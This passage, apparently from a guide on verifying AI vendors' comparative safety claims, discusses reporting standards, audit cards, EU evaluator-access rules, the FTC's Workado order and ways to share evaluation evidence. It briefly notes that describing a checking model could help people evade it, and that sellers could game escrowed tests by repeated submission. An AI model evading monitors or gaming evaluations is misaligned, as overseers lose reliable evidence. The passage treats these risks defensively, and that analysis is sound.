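| The exact model version | The versions of every model in the pool and of the baseline |
| The safeguards active during the test | The safeguards on both sides, and the routing rules |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty | The uncertainty of the difference between the two products |
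| Results under other conditions, such as ablations | Results with each model removed, alone and together |
| A human baseline or another comparison point | The named rival's results on the same tasks with the same judge |

STREAM also asks what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down in advance. It asks about notable disagreements over what the results mean, and how long the developer allowed for interpreting them before release. Having to answer these questions would make it harder for a seller to present a disappointing test as a success.

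The standard covers the quality of the report, so a developer could get full marks for completely describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that even a very detailed report may not allow others to replicate the results, because the developer may have used private versions of the models or tests.

The proposed "Audit Cards" would record the evaluators' resources and any independent review. This would help buyers distinguish between the different arrangements that sellers call independent.

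The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the models' reasoning, their internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code makes exceptions if a company has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

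The code is about models, so a seller that only combines other companies' models may not have to follow it. The evaluators would assess the risk from a single model, which they could do well without comparing it with a rival.

The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but decided not to release it publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Buyers outside government and its partners can't read the framework, so they can't check whether a seller's test meets it.

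### The Workado order

A seller may also have a legal duty to support its percentages. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against misleading advertising, and in April 2025 it announced a complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

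The FTC alleged that Workado trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively, while telling customers it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A detector may do well on one kind of text and fail on another. Similarly, System S may be safer only on the tasks its seller chose.

Workado settled. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. Under the order, Workado may advertise how well its detector works only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it at the time. The FTC says the company must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

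The order binds only Workado, and it settled the allegations without a court ruling on them. But the FTC based its case on a general law against deceptive practices, so a company that advertises an 80% lower risk rate without adequate evidence could face a similar complaint. The words "at the time it is made" matter for products that change often, because a seller that repeats the 80% figure after replacing half its models may no longer have evidence for it.

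The order does not require Workado to publish its evidence, and it does not specify how many trials or what kind of baseline would be enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects that companies will need information about how they trained and tested a model, but notes that the standards are still developing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

### Reasons for secrecy and partial answers

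Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Publishing successful attacks could help criminals, and describing a checking model publicly could help people evade it. Published test items can leak into training data. Transcripts may contain customers' information. Routing rules may be a seller's main commercial advantage, which is why Sakana AI won't say which model handled a request.

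None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of trials, the number of failures or the version of the baseline. A seller can also publish a summary with one line for each task and system, giving the category of harm, the number of attempts and the result, but not the text of the attack. For 500 tasks and two systems, that is 1,000 lines. Anyone could then calculate confidence intervals, count the severe failures and check whether a few tasks caused most of the difference between the systems.

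A trusted third party can check the details that must stay private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. Some developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

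With an escrowed test set, a third party holds the tasks, runs both products on them and gives the developers only the results. This keeps the seller from tuning its product on the tasks directly. The third party also has to limit how often the seller can submit new versions, because otherwise the seller can keep submitting until one gets a lucky score.

The third party should state what it checked, what it was not allowed to see and who paid it. A buyer learns far more from "We ran both products on 500 tasks that neither developer had seen, and counted 25 failures against 5" than from "We reviewed the evaluation", which could mean that an expert read the seller's summary for an hour. The more detailed statement still doesn't reveal any attacks.
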